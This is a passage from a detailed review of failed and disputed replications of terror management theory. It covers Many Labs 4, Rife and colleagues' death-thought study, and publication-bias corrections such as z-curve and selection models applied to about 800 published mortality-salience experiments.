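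The result also undermines the theory's explanation of attitudes. In *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts*, the theory's founders propose that worldview defence grows as unconscious thoughts of death become more accessible. If these thoughts are most accessible at the start and then fade, it is hard to see why worldview defence would appear only after a delay.

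A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that people complete GRA_ _ as "grave" straight after the writing task because they are still consciously thinking about death. But the defender would then have to give up the claim that people suppress these thoughts at once. There would also be little effect after a delay, when the theory predicts one. If the delay made no difference to students who wrote about dental pain, the pooled figures imply that writing about death added about 0.27 death-related words without a delay and only about 0.07 after one.

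Rife and colleagues contrast their finding with a 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which Steinman and Updegraff concluded that longer delays went with higher death-thought accessibility. But studies with long and short delays may differ in other ways, including who ran them and which results were published. Rife and colleagues assigned the delay at random within each laboratory, which is a better test of its effect.

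Their delay, reading about a hotel, was short, though, and may have been too short. Darrell reports that earlier studies found larger effects after 7 to 20 minutes than after 2 to 6. But Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, say the usual view is that suppression breaks down after 2 to 6 minutes. Rife and colleagues also recorded how long each student spent on the article and found no consistent relationship between that time and the number of death-related words.

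Darrell tested longer delays directly. In the first study, 180 students wrote about death or television and then did the lexical-decision task after 0, 5, 10 or 15 minutes. Those who had written about death recognised death words faster than the control group only after 10 minutes, averaging 512 milliseconds against 585. In the second study, 148 online participants judged a flag-burning and an immigrant who destroyed crops. Those who had written about death were harsher than the control group after 15 minutes, more lenient after 5, and no different after 0 or 10. So worldview defence did not appear at 10 minutes, the only delay at which death thoughts had been more accessible. Darrell had allowed that the defence might come later than the thoughts, but with about 20 people in each group, the pattern looks to me like noise.

 

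LaPorte, Emanuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring American adults' perceptions about human existence*, also looked for suppression followed by a rise. Sheldon Solomon, one of the theory's founders, was on the team. They surveyed 1,000 American adults, using a questionnaire about death anxiety as the reminder. Participants completed word fragments before and after a three-to-five-minute mood checklist. Scores rose on one list of fragments and fell on the other, whether or not people had received the reminder first. LaPorte and colleagues suspect that the reminder was too weak or that the task works badly online.

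The second published comment on the replication, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, calls ignoring the contradiction a step towards "degenerative science". The philosopher Imre Lakatos used similar language for research programmes whose defenders keep adding assumptions to explain unfavourable results.

### Students, online, during a pandemic

All the participants in the 22 laboratories were students, and the average age in each sample ranged from about 19 to 31, so the results may not hold for older people. Most of the samples were more than 70% female.

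Nobody supervised the writing either, and some people put little effort into online tasks. Leung and colleagues recruited paid online workers for their first experiment and discarded 246 of the 449 eligible responses because people had copied text from websites, typed single words or given the same answer throughout. Students may be more conscientious, and Rife and colleagues screened out those who ignored the instructions, but some of the rest may have written about death without thinking much about it.

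Translation caused problems on the generation task, where students at one German laboratory produced no death-related words. The results were consistent when the researchers left out German-language participants or kept only English-language ones.

The timing is harder to deal with, because the data were collected over about a year of the COVID-19 pandemic, starting in spring 2020. Rife and colleagues reason that the pandemic kept death in people's minds, so the effects they found may be larger than in normal times. Lishner and Groves think the opposite is at least as plausible, because people who had been coping with news of death for months might react less to another reminder. The pandemic could also have made the dental-pain group think about death, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Repeating the experiment now would help settle this.

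### Ordinary priming or a weak first link

One of Rife and colleagues' two interpretations is that they observed ordinary priming. Anyone who has just written about a subject finds related words easier to think of, and a student who has written about dental pain would probably complete TOO_ _ as "tooth" more often than usual. This kind of priming is much better established than the claim that words about old age make people walk slowly. It also explains the delay result without further assumptions, since the related words become harder to think of as the student reads about a hotel. However, the researchers did not check whether other topics prime their own words just as well.

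The other interpretation is that the writing task starts the process that terror management theorists describe, but too weakly to change attitudes. This would reconcile the result with Many Labs 4, which found no effect on attitudes. Lishner and Groves compare the task to a hot plate that people report as warm but that never gets hot enough to hurt. On the generation task, only 76 of the 329 students who wrote about death and had no delay produced any death-related words. If worldview defence begins only when death thoughts are much more accessible than they were for these students, the writing task would not trigger it.

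If the writing task affects attitudes only by making death thoughts more accessible, its effect on attitudes is roughly its effect on accessibility multiplied by the correlation between accessibility and attitudes. If that correlation were 0.3, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations on accessibility would produce an effect of about 0.05 on attitudes, and researchers would need around 12,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

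This interpretation preserves the theory but weakens the evidence for it. Most of the older experiments used the same two questions, and their average effect on attitudes and behaviour was 0.82. Even if accessibility determined attitudes completely, an effect of 0.17 on accessibility could not produce one of 0.82. The fragment task is noisy, so the true effect on accessibility is probably larger than 0.17, but about 96% of the variation in scores would have to be noise for it to reach 0.82. Lishner and Groves suggest that people taking part online today may be less engaged than earlier participants, which might explain some of the difference. Otherwise, the older experiments overestimated the effects, or the effects arose in a way the theory doesn't describe.

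Nobody has said how accessible death thoughts must become before people defend their worldview, so defenders of the theory can blame any null result on a weak reminder. Rife and colleagues propose repeating the attitude experiments without a delay and comparing death with other primed topics. If attitudes still did not change, and death proved no easier to prime than the other topics, they think it might be right to conclude that death is less special than the theory holds. To test the threshold idea, researchers would also need to use a stronger reminder and measure death-related words and attitudes in the same experiment.

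## Whether the classic effect appears when the experiment is repeated

A weak reminder of death might still change attitudes, which were the outcome in 72.6% of the experiments in one large review, according to Sætrevik and Sjåstad. The classic experiment compares ratings of two writers, one who praises the participant's country and one who criticises it. Since 2015 several teams have repeated this experiment or a close variant, usually with more people than the originals, and have generally found no effect. The main exception is a reanalysis by supporters of the theory, who kept less than a third of the data from the largest project.

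### The 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories

In 1994 Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two colleagues published a version of the experiment in which Americans wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated a pro-American and an anti-American author. Those who wrote about death preferred the pro-American author by a wider margin. *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science network FORRT, lists one attempt to replicate the paper, Many Labs 4, and records it as a failure.

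Klein and colleagues wanted to test whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise. For this they needed a result that would probably hold up, that was thought to depend on practical know-how, and that had experts willing to help. They chose this experiment because terror management theory seemed to offer all three, not because they doubted the result.

Klein and colleagues randomly assigned half of the laboratories to an "in-house" version. These laboratories knew which study to repeat but could not ask any expert for advice, so they had to design the experiment from the published description. The other half followed a single "author-advised" procedure, which Klein and colleagues had worked out in long exchanges with several of the original authors. Twelve samples were in-house and nine were author-advised. Pace University and the universities of Wisconsin and Kansas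 each supplied one of each, so the 21 samples came from 18 universities. Students took part between September 2016 and May 2017.

*When American college students contemplate their eventual death, how pro-US are they?*, by Howard, Alvarez and colleagues, describes one of the in-house versions, run at Ithaca College in New York. The 98 students wrote about death or television, then read two essays supposedly written by foreigners. The favourable essay was about freedom and safety, and the hostile one was about income inequality and self-centred Americans. Students rated how likeable, intelligent and knowledgeable each author was. Writing about death made no significant difference to the gap between the two authors' ratings (p = 0.947). It seemed to raise both authors' ratings, though only one increase was significant, and barely. The students also liked the anti-American author better than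 the pro-American one.

In 2022, Klein and colleagues reported an effect of g = 0.07 across all the laboratories (95% interval −0.03 to 0.17). If the true effect were 0.07, the typical person who wrote about death would favour the pro-American author more than about 53% of the control group did. With the average effect in the older literature, that figure would be 79%.

These data are consistent with no effect or a tiny one, such as the 0.05 estimated earlier for a writing task that works only through death-thought accessibility. Detecting an effect of 0.07 with 80% probability would take about 3,200 people per group. Sætrevik and Sjåstad estimate that the typical older experiment had about 23 per group.

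The project could not answer its original question of whether expert advice improves the effect, because neither version produced one. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would explain. In *ML4 Supplemental Results in rMarkdown*, Klein also analysed the ratings of the two authors separately, because a reminder that raised both, as at Ithaca, would leave the gap between them unchanged. He found no significant effect on either. His preregistered model often failed to produce an answer because most sites had run only one study, so he used a simpler model.

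### Which participants to count

Published accounts of Many Labs 4 give different sample sizes. The full sample was 2,281 people, of whom 2,225 rated both authors in full. The 2019 preprint by Klein and colleagues gives 2,220. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports that the main analysis in the 2022 article covers only 1,544.

Most of the difference comes from the date on which Klein and colleagues posted their preregistration, 15 February 2017, when some in-house laboratories had already started collecting data. For the 2022 article they excluded all data collected before that day, which removed 566 people. They also dropped three more laboratories with too few participants, which removed another 115. Hoogeveen and colleagues call the first exclusion wasteful. The lead team had not looked at any of the early data when it wrote its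 plan, so the data could not have influenced the plan, and the in-house laboratories were free to design their own studies anyway.

The public argument began over the rule about small laboratories. Under the preregistration, a sample would be included if it reached 60 participants, but the preprint included every sample regardless of size. In February 2020 Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, responded with a paper whose title warned that researchers who ignore their registered plan may miss a real effect. They were right about the departure from the plan, but they kept only laboratories with at least 40 people per condition, or 80 in total, which the preregistration gives as a recruitment target and not as a reason for exclusion. In those laboratories they found a significant effect in the predicted direction. For their main conclusions they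 also left out every in-house sample, arguing that the effect depends on procedural details that only the experts would get right.

Excluding small samples from a pooled analysis lowers its statistical power, even though low power is the reason given for excluding them. A small study can easily miss an effect on its own, but a pooled analysis already gives small laboratories less weight, so removing them discards information.

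Both sides agreed on a second set of exclusions, suggested by the original authors. If people defend their own worldview, a student who does not feel American has little reason to defend America. So each side ran its analysis three times, first with everyone who had answered the questions, then with only white participants born in the United States, and then with only those who also scored at least 7 out of 9 on American identity. At the author-advised laboratories, 56.5% of participants qualified for the second analysis and 33.8% for the third. Many in-house laboratories had not recorded the necessary information, and whenever either side used in-house data, it kept all the participants, treating them as if they met the criteria.

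Hoogeveen and colleagues reanalysed both sides' selections and added their own, which included every laboratory and applied the rules about participants to all of them. They compared the hypotheses with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 5 for no effect means that the data are five times more probable if there is no effect than if there is some positive effect that is the same in every laboratory. In the table, figures above 1 favour no effect and figures below 1 favour an effect.

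| Selection | Participants | Laboratories | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein: everyone with complete answers | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 |
| Klein: white and US-born | 1,223 | 17 | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) | 4.2 |
| Klein: also strongly American | 1,070 | 17 | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21) | 4.5 |
| Chatard: everyone with complete answers | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 |
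| Chatard: white and US-born | 378 | 7 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 0.95 |
| Chatard: also strongly American | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.79 |
| Hoogeveen: everyone with complete answers | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 |
| Hoogeveen: white and US-born | 983 | 16 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.12) | 14.0 |
| Hoogeveen: also strongly American | 272 | 9 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 |

How much these results should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Given Klein's main selection, someone who thought the effect was as likely to exist as not should now put its probability at about 16%, and someone who was 90% sure of it should still be about 63% sure. Given the fullest selection, the second person's confidence should fall to about 47%.

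In Chatard's rows, the estimate rises from 0.08 to 0.18 as the participants become more American, which is the direction the theory predicts, but the intervals also widen and all of them include zero. The Bayes factors are so close to 1 that the data barely distinguish the hypotheses. A sample of 225 people, about a tenth of the original, would give roughly a 27% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18.

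The strictest rows also show how fragile that estimate is. Both selections contain only author-advised participants, because no in-house laboratory had measured American identity. Hoogeveen's selection differs from Chatard's mainly by including two small laboratories, with 47 people between them, and the estimate drops from 0.18 to 0.05. That makes the estimate too unstable to rely on, but a sample of 272 does not rule out a modest effect among patriotic Americans.

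Chatard and colleagues' result was significant, but Hoogeveen and colleagues' intervals for the same selections include zero, so the choice of statistical model must matter as well. Hoogeveen and colleagues let the effect differ between laboratories and estimated everything from individual participants' data. With only seven laboratories, this probably gives a wider interval than conventional pooling of laboratory averages.

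To see how much the choices mattered overall, they combined all the proposed rules: three for participants, three for the size of the laboratory, two for the protocol, two for the date, and two for whether the participant rules applied to in-house samples. That makes 72 combinations, but many select exactly the same people, which leaves 45 different data sets. In 43 of them the evidence favoured no effect. The other two favoured an effect by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, and each used less than half of the data. The 45 data sets overlap heavily, so the 43 results are far from independent. But the analysis does rule out the possibility that Klein and colleagues got their null result by a lucky choice of exclusions.

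Hoogeveen and colleagues also departed from their own preregistration, which mentioned only the first of the three participant rules. They later added the other two, along with the rules about dates and in-house samples. The theory's founders had asked for the stricter participant rules, so adding them mostly gave the effect more chances to appear.

A more serious objection is that a Bayes factor comparing an effect with no effect depends on how large the researchers expect the effect to be, and they expected around 0.4. When they halved that, the factor in favour of no effect fell from 5.4 to 2.9 for Klein's main selection and from 10.3 to 5.3 for the fullest selection. So the data count heavily against a medium-sized effect but only mildly against a small one. Even so, across the 45 data sets and four alternative sets of expectations, only 12 of 180 analyses favoured an effect.

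They also tested the bolder idea that reminders of death have an effect in the predicted direction in every laboratory, though its size varies. On Klein's main selection, the data favoured no effect over this idea by 629 to 1. That ratio depends heavily on how much variation one expects between laboratories, and under one reasonable alternative it drops to about 25 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

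### Norway, online Americans and essays about animals

Other replications have changed the country, the essays or how they recruited people. Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran their first experiment in Bergen in the autumn of 2015, a year before Many Labs 4 began. Their 101 participants were psychology students who wrote about death or toothache in a soundproofed booth. The students then spent about five minutes on a colour-naming task, which could serve as the delay the theory requires, before rating essays for and against Norway. The researchers had adapted these from the American essays, replacing a detail about picking fruit with one about working as a shop clerk.

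Students who had written about toothache preferred the patriotic author by 2.4 points on a nine-point scale, and those who had written about death preferred him by 2.3. The standardised difference was 0.04, in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A sample of 100 would usually detect an effect of 0.6 but often miss one of 0.3, so this result alone shows only that the effect is not as large as the older literature suggests.

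The second experiment was much larger, with 784 Americans taking part online on 12 July 2019 for 50 cents each. They wrote about either death or toothache, filled in a mood checklist (the most common delay task in the literature), and read the traditional essays for and against the United States. The researchers read every answer to the writing task and judged 98% relevant. People who had written about toothache preferred the pro-American author by 1.17 points, and those who had written about death by 1.15. With this many people, the data are consistent with an effect of at most about 0.13 in the predicted direction. Writing about death did not make people identify more strongly as Americans either.

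In one part of the study, Sætrevik and Sjåstad asked participants to divide an imaginary lottery prize of about a million dollars between their family, friends and charity. In Norway, those who had written about death gave 23.1% to friends and charities, and the others gave 16.9%. The difference was not significant but was in the direction the theory predicts, since a person who wants to be remembered might be generous outside the family. In the larger American sample, those who had written about death gave significantly less to friends and charities than the others (p = 0.036). If the Norwegian result had been a little stronger and the researchers had stopped there, it could have been published as more support for the theory.

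*Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) repeated a 2001 experiment on a different kind of worldview, the belief that humans are distinct from animals. In the original, people who had answered questions about their death gave a higher rating to an essay arguing for this belief, presumably because animals die. The repeat, with 128 volunteers, found no evidence of an effect. That sample would very probably have detected an effect near the old average, but it could easily have missed a small one.

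In 2021, the psychologist Simon Schindler and colleagues reported another failure to find worldview defence. In 2023, *Not so terrifying after all?* described five studies, each with a separate sample, in which Treger, Benau and Timko expected the basic effect to appear. It did not, and the average effect in their pooled data did not differ significantly from zero. They wondered whether the cause was their methods, their online recruitment or changes in society. Because they had set out to extend the theory, their failures are hard to attribute to hostility towards it.

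Successful replications are much harder to find. Sætrevik and Sjåstad wrote in 2022 that few, if any, preregistered direct replications with open data had shown a robust effect. For worldview defence, Chatard and colleagues' reanalysis comes closest to a success, but it depends on a selection they made after the data were public. Rife and colleagues' replication was more successful, but it concerned death-related words, not attitudes.

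### Election timing, procedure and changed students

At least one original author objected to Many Labs 4 before anyone could know the result, telling Klein and colleagues that he or she would not run the study at that time. Data collection began in the last weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign and continued into the first months of Donald Trump's presidency. This might have mattered because students who were angry about the election might not have wanted to defend America, or because the news might already have left both groups feeling threatened.

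The 2022 article's main sample contains nobody who took part during the campaign or the weeks around the vote, yet it shows no effect. Of the 798 author-advised participants, 797 took part after 15 February 2017, and the article drops all the earlier in-house data. Sætrevik and Sjåstad also found no effect in Norway in 2015 or in the United States in July 2019, sixteen months before the next presidential election, which makes it harder to attribute the 2022 result to the early Trump presidency being an unusual time.

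Klein and colleagues acknowledge that reminders of death might change attitudes only in certain political climates, or around catastrophes such as terrorist attacks. Researchers could test that by running the same preregistered experiment several times a year and predicting when the effect should appear. But the theory's supporters found large effects in early experiments run when there was no national emergency, and those results are harder to explain if the effect needs a crisis.

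Many Labs 4 was designed to test the argument about procedure. Klein and colleagues found no difference between the author-advised and in-house laboratories, and even Chatard's selection of the larger author-advised ones gives an estimate of only 0.08 when it includes all participants. They concede that they may not have captured the exact expertise that matters, and some of the original authors may not endorse every choice in the replication. But Klein and colleagues argue that other researchers should be able to reproduce a standard experiment from the published article, and that failing to do so even with the authors' help is a problem in itself. The obvious test is for the theory's supporters to run the experiment in the way they think best, as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the result before anyone collects data. Klein and colleagues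 called for a study in this style in 2019, but did not specify that the theory's supporters should run it.

Large multi-laboratory projects may be bad at finding effects, whatever theory they test. Psychologists have tried to reproduce priming effects in more than a dozen such projects, with almost no success. Bored students and experimenters with no stake in the result might explain some of these failures. However, the first Many Labs project reproduced ten of its thirteen effects in 2014, and Rife and colleagues detected a very small increase in death-related words with unsupervised students online. Many Labs 4 required each laboratory to film a rehearsal with an experimenter, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation there.

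The most interesting reply is that students have changed. In the 1990 experiments, everyone preferred the author who praised the United States, but students at Ithaca in 2016–17 preferred the critic. If a student's worldview includes the belief that America is unequal and selfish, the theory predicts that a reminder of death should make her like the critic more. A scoring method that treats support for America as the defence would record her reaction as the opposite of the predicted effect. A sample with both kinds of student could therefore show an average effect of zero even if every student was defending her worldview.

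The results so far don't support this reply. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's American participants preferred the pro-American essay, and the more conservative they were, the stronger the preference. If the reply were right, the reminder of death should have moved conservatives one way and liberals the other, but it made no difference anywhere along the political scale. In Norway the researchers also used a value that nearly everyone in the sample shared. Students read two essays about how the country should respond to a terrorist attack four years earlier, one defending democratic rights and the other favouring surveillance and censorship. They preferred the democratic essay by about three points out of nine, and writing about death did not significantly increase that preference (3.1 points against 2.9).

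A new study can't show whether students in 1994 would have reacted differently, but it could test whether people who hold the old worldview react now. The data from Many Labs 4 give an idea of how large that study would need to be. If the effect among strongly identifying white Americans is 0.18, as Chatard's strictest selection suggests, a researcher would need about 970 of them for an 80% chance of detecting it. If recruits qualified at the same rate as students in the author-advised laboratories, the researcher would have to recruit nearly 2,900.

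## What 800 published studies show after correction for selective publication

The replications cover only a few designs, mostly variations on the two essays about a country. Psychologists have run hundreds of other experiments on reminders of death, and a defender of the theory can reasonably ask why a few failed replications should outweigh them. Those experiments looked like solid evidence in 2010, when Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher pooled 277 of them from 164 articles and found an average effect of r = .35, or a d of about 0.75. Other psychologists have put the average d at 0.82. Effects in the 277 experiments were larger among Americans and among students, the kind of people Many Labs 4 later recruited.

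An average of published studies is misleading if researchers mostly publish their successes. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and three colleagues (2025), including Steven Heine of the meaning maintenance model, therefore repeated the analysis with statistical methods that try to correct for the missing studies. They included between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method.

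Chen and colleagues made their data public, and Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has reanalysed them several times on his blog, Replication Index. In *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026), he reports that the uncorrected average effect is 0.81, so the literature looked much as it had in 2010. Chen and colleagues reported corrected averages from −0.11 to 0.36.

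### Four ways to allow for missing studies

One method of correction compares the results of small and large studies. Suppose that reminders of death have no effect and that researchers publish only significant results in the predicted direction. With 28 people in each group, the average in this literature, a difference has to reach about 0.54 standard deviations to be significant, so the published differences would average about 0.6. With 200 in each group, the threshold is about 0.20 and the average would be about 0.23. Published effects would therefore be much larger in small studies than in large ones.

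Researchers can plot each study's effect against its standard error, which measures how far chance typically pushes a study of that size from the truth. They draw a line through the points and extend it to a standard error of zero, where a study would be infinitely large. In this example, the line gives an estimated effect of zero, which is correct. Statisticians call this straight-line version PET. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error, which gives a curve that flattens out among the large studies and usually produces a higher estimate. By convention, researchers use PEESE only if PET finds a significant positive effect.

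A selection model estimates the spread of true effects across studies and the chance that a result is published. The usual version assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. The chance of publication depends on a result's p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed). Software then finds the combination that best reproduces the published results. For the terror management literature, the model estimated that only 26% of non-significant results had made it into the data.

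P-curve estimates studies' power from how small their p-values are, using only the significant results. If there is no effect, p-values between 0 and .05 are equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones should fall below .01. About two-fifths would if all the studies had 25% power, and about three-quarters would if they had 80% power.

Z-curve, which Schimmack helped develop, applies similar reasoning but allows power to differ between studies. It converts each significant result into a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. From these it estimates the average power of the significant studies and the average power of all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones. For example, if researchers ran 100 studies with 5% power and 100 with 50% power, the average power of all 200 would be 27.5%, and about 55 would come out significant. About 50 of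 those would come from the group with 50% power, so the average power of the significant studies would be about 46%.

The table gives the results for the terror management literature, with 95% intervals where the sources report them.

| Method | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Effect size with no correction | 0.81 |
| Selection model | Average true effect across all studies | 0.36 |
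| PET | Effect in an infinitely large study, from a straight line | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) |
| PEESE | Effect in an infinitely large study, from a curve | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |
| P-curve | Average power of the significant studies | 25% (21% to 29%) |
| Z-curve | Average power of the significant studies | 19% (12% to 25%) |
| Z-curve | Average power of all studies run | 8% (5% to 17%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the studies detected real effects, which vary greatly in size. They also conclude that most of the studies had too little power and that many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume an effect of r = .18 (a d of about 0.37), which is close to the selection model's estimate. If that figure is right, the typical person reminded of death scores above about 64% of the control group, compared with 77% at the 2010 average.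 They recommend following experts' instructions on procedure strictly, although in Many Labs 4 the author-advised laboratories found no effect either.

### Why the corrections disagree

Some of the results only seem to conflict, because the methods estimate different things. A selection model and PET estimate the average effect across all studies, including those without significant results. P-curve and the first z-curve figure describe only the significant studies, which tend to be studies of larger effects. If true effects vary a lot, the overall average could be near zero even though most of the significant studies investigated real effects.

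The regression and the selection model are also fragile here. PET, the regression, gives a negative effect, which would mean that reminders of death tend to do the opposite of what the theory predicts. When *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* (2026), another of Schimmack's posts, left out the largest 10% of the effects, the estimate rose from −0.11 to 0.29. Removing the largest effects raised the estimate because many of them came from tiny studies, which had been tilting the regression line. PET can also mislead if researchers sensibly recruit more people when they expect a weaker effect, because small studies then report larger effects for a reason unrelated to publication.

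The selection model's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that effects follow a bell curve. Only about 2% of the effect sizes in the data are negative, but Chen and colleagues fitted a version that assumed non-significant results were equally likely to be published in either direction. When Schimmack allowed the chances to differ by direction, the model estimated that 99% of the negative results were missing, and its average effect fell from 0.36 to −0.34. A bell curve wide enough to include the very large positive effects must also extend far below zero, where there is almost no data, so the model estimates that many negative studies are missing.

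The −0.34 estimate mainly shows that 0.36 depends on a default setting, and Schimmack does not accept −0.34 as a description of what death reminders do. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in JASP and R*, explain how to run these methods without programming, but researchers still have to check whether the assumptions suit their data. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, propose plotting the distribution of z-scores each model predicts over the distribution in the published studies, so that a badly fitting model is easy to see.

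The methods may disagree mainly because Chen and colleagues gave them different data. The selection model and the regressions used the size of the difference between groups in each study, while p-curve and z-curve used the significance test of each study's main hypothesis. Schimmack ran the methods on both sets of data in *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025). The table includes p-uniform, a relative of p-curve that estimates an effect size from the significant results.

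| Method | Effect-size data | Significance-test data |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model, average effect | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Selection model, standard deviation of true effects | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| PET | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| PEESE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| P-uniform, significant studies only | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Z-curve, significant studies only | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The estimates are much closer together with the significance tests. The average effect across all studies is between zero and 0.1, and the true average among the significant studies is a little under 0.3. The first range excludes the PEESE estimate, which by convention is not used when PET shows no effect.

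In the 2026 post, Schimmack says that the effect-size data contain a coding mistake. Researchers comparing two groups can report the result as a t-value or as an F-value, which is the square of t. He believes that Chen and colleagues entered F-values as though they were t-values. With 28 people per group, a t of 2.5 corresponds to an effect of 0.67, but the same result reported as F = 6.25 would become an effect of 1.67 if read as a t. This mistake would enlarge every significant effect reported as an F and make the studies look far more varied than they are. He now gets an average effect of 0.17 from the significance tests, about half the recommended 0.37.

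Such a mistake would explain the unusually large effects, and anyone with the public data and the original articles can check for it. But Schimmack has not been consistent about it. *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False*, also from 2026, uses the effect-size data without mentioning any mistake, and reports an average of 0.52 and a median of 0.34 after correction. If the data contain the error, those figures can't be trusted. Until somebody compares the entries with the articles, the significance-test data are safer, because they don't depend on converting results into effect sizes.

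### How many findings could be false positives

In the 2025 Replication Index post that declared the theory dead, Schimmack used his own z-curve analysis to estimate the average power of all the studies at 11%, with an interval from 5% to 21%. His estimate differs slightly from the published 8% because he fitted the curve in another way. His 2022 analysis of 4,014 test results from 259 articles had already shown the pile-up of results just past the significance threshold that leads to such low estimates.

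He converts the estimate into a limit on false positives with a formula from the statistician Branko Sorić:

maximum share of false positives = (1/EDR − 1) × α/(1 − α)

EDR, the expected discovery rate, is the estimated average power of all the studies, and α is the significance threshold of .05. For an EDR of 11%, the formula gives (9.09 − 1) × 0.0526, or 43%.

The formula follows from a worst case. Imagine 1,000 experiments with an average power of 11%, which yield 110 significant results. False positives make up the largest possible share of these if every experiment on a real effect succeeds, because then the fewest real effects are needed to reach 110. In that case, 63 experiments test real effects. The other 937 test effects that don't exist, and 5% of them, about 47, are significant by chance. So 47 of the 110 significant results, or 43%, are false.

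Experiments with 28 people per group would rarely have 100% power, so the actual share of false positives should be below the limit if 11% is correct. If the experiments on real effects had 30% power, for example, the share would be about 35%. The 11% estimate is a larger source of uncertainty. The limit falls to 20% at the top of the estimate's interval (21%) and rises to 100% at the bottom (5%). Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, use the published estimate of 8% and give a limit of 57%, with a range from 26% to 100%. They stress that this does not show that the other 43% of findings are true.

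The claim that every finding could be false is weaker than it sounds. If none of the effects were real and researchers had published only the chance positives, the significant studies would have an average power of 5%. Z-curve estimates 19%, with an interval of 12% to 25% that excludes 5%. Soto and Schimmack acknowledge that this gives a less pessimistic picture. The estimate is also more secure than the other z-curve figure, 8% or 11%, because it describes studies whose results are in the data, while the other depends on guessing how many unpublished studies exist. Chen and colleagues therefore have good grounds for saying that some of the studies detected real effects, though neither side can identify which ones.

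Z-curve also assumes that researchers ran studies honestly and did not publish the failures. If they tried several analyses until one was significant, there would be fewer unpublished failures than z-curve infers, and its estimate of the power of all studies would be too low. This would not help the theory much because, as Soto and Schimmack point out, flexible analysis also raises the risk of false positives. Sorić's formula, which assumes that tests of non-existent effects succeed 5% of the time, would then understate the limit.

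Some statisticians, including Pek and colleagues in 2024, reject the whole approach. They argue that power is a probability about data not yet collected, so calculating it for a finished study is a basic error. Soto and Schimmack reply that someone who has tossed a coin and seen heads can still ask how likely heads would be on another toss, and can estimate this poorly from one toss but well from hundreds. Their reply seems right as far as it goes. It is sensible to ask how often the original researchers would succeed if they repeated their own studies with new participants, and average power estimates that.

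If researchers could repeat the significant studies exactly, with the same sample sizes and new participants, about 19% should come out significant again. The interval around this estimate, 12% to 25%, is narrow enough to be useful, although critics worry about imprecision. Real replications always differ somewhat from the originals, and according to Soto and Schimmack they usually succeed at a rate between the two z-curve figures, which would be 8% and 19% for terror management.

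### One small effect or many different ones

The main disagreement that bears on whether part of the literature can be rescued is about how much the studies differ. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.72 for the true effects, so 95% of them would lie between −1.05 and 1.77. An effect of 1.77 is nearly as large as the difference in height between men and women. If effects vary that much, the average is of little interest, and researchers should look for the designs that work.

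Schimmack found little variation in the significance tests. He fitted one model in which every study has the same power and another in which power varies, and the data did not clearly favour either. In the equal-power model, nearly all the studies have about 12% power, which with 28 people per group corresponds to a true effect of about 0.2. So if there is no variation, every study has a small true effect, and none of the findings in the predicted direction are false positives. Schimmack accepts this but adds that a critic could equally call the effect negligible in every study. Either way, none of the studies would have a strong design.

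The studies may still differ, although his test could not demonstrate it from these data. In a later article, he and Soto instead treat the gap between the two z-curve figures (8% and 19%) as a sign that power does vary. Both analyses identify 15 studies with z-scores above 6. Chance would produce a result that extreme about once in 500 million attempts, and flexible analysis could not produce it either. Soto and Schimmack suggest that terror management researchers examine these studies to find what sets them apart. Schimmack warns that calculation errors or fraud could also explain the extreme scores.

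An earlier preprint of *Managing the terror of publication bias*, a preregistered p-curve analysis of 860 studies, found higher power in studies with more than one delay between the reminder and the outcome. It also found higher power in studies that tested for an overall effect than in those that tested for moderators, the factors an effect depends on. The theory's founders would expect the finding about delays. But studies with several delay tasks may differ from others in many ways, and Rife and colleagues, who assigned the delay at random, found that death-related thoughts faded after it. The finding about overall effects is awkward for defenders who attribute failed replications to missing moderators, because the published studies of moderators had lower power.

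Newer studies might be better, because psychologists began to reform their methods in 2011. Chen and colleagues report stronger evidence from studies published after that year. For studies published after 2015, Schimmack put the upper limit on false positives at 22%, but with an interval from 12% to 100%. The year of publication made no difference once he took sample size into account. The newer studies have more participants, but he found no sign that they are better in other ways.

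### How many people a study needs

The corrected averages imply that studies need very different sample sizes to detect the effect. Each row of the table gives the chance that a study would detect the effect if one of the estimates were its true size.

| True effect (d) | Where it comes from | Power with 28 per group | Power with 200 per group | People per group needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
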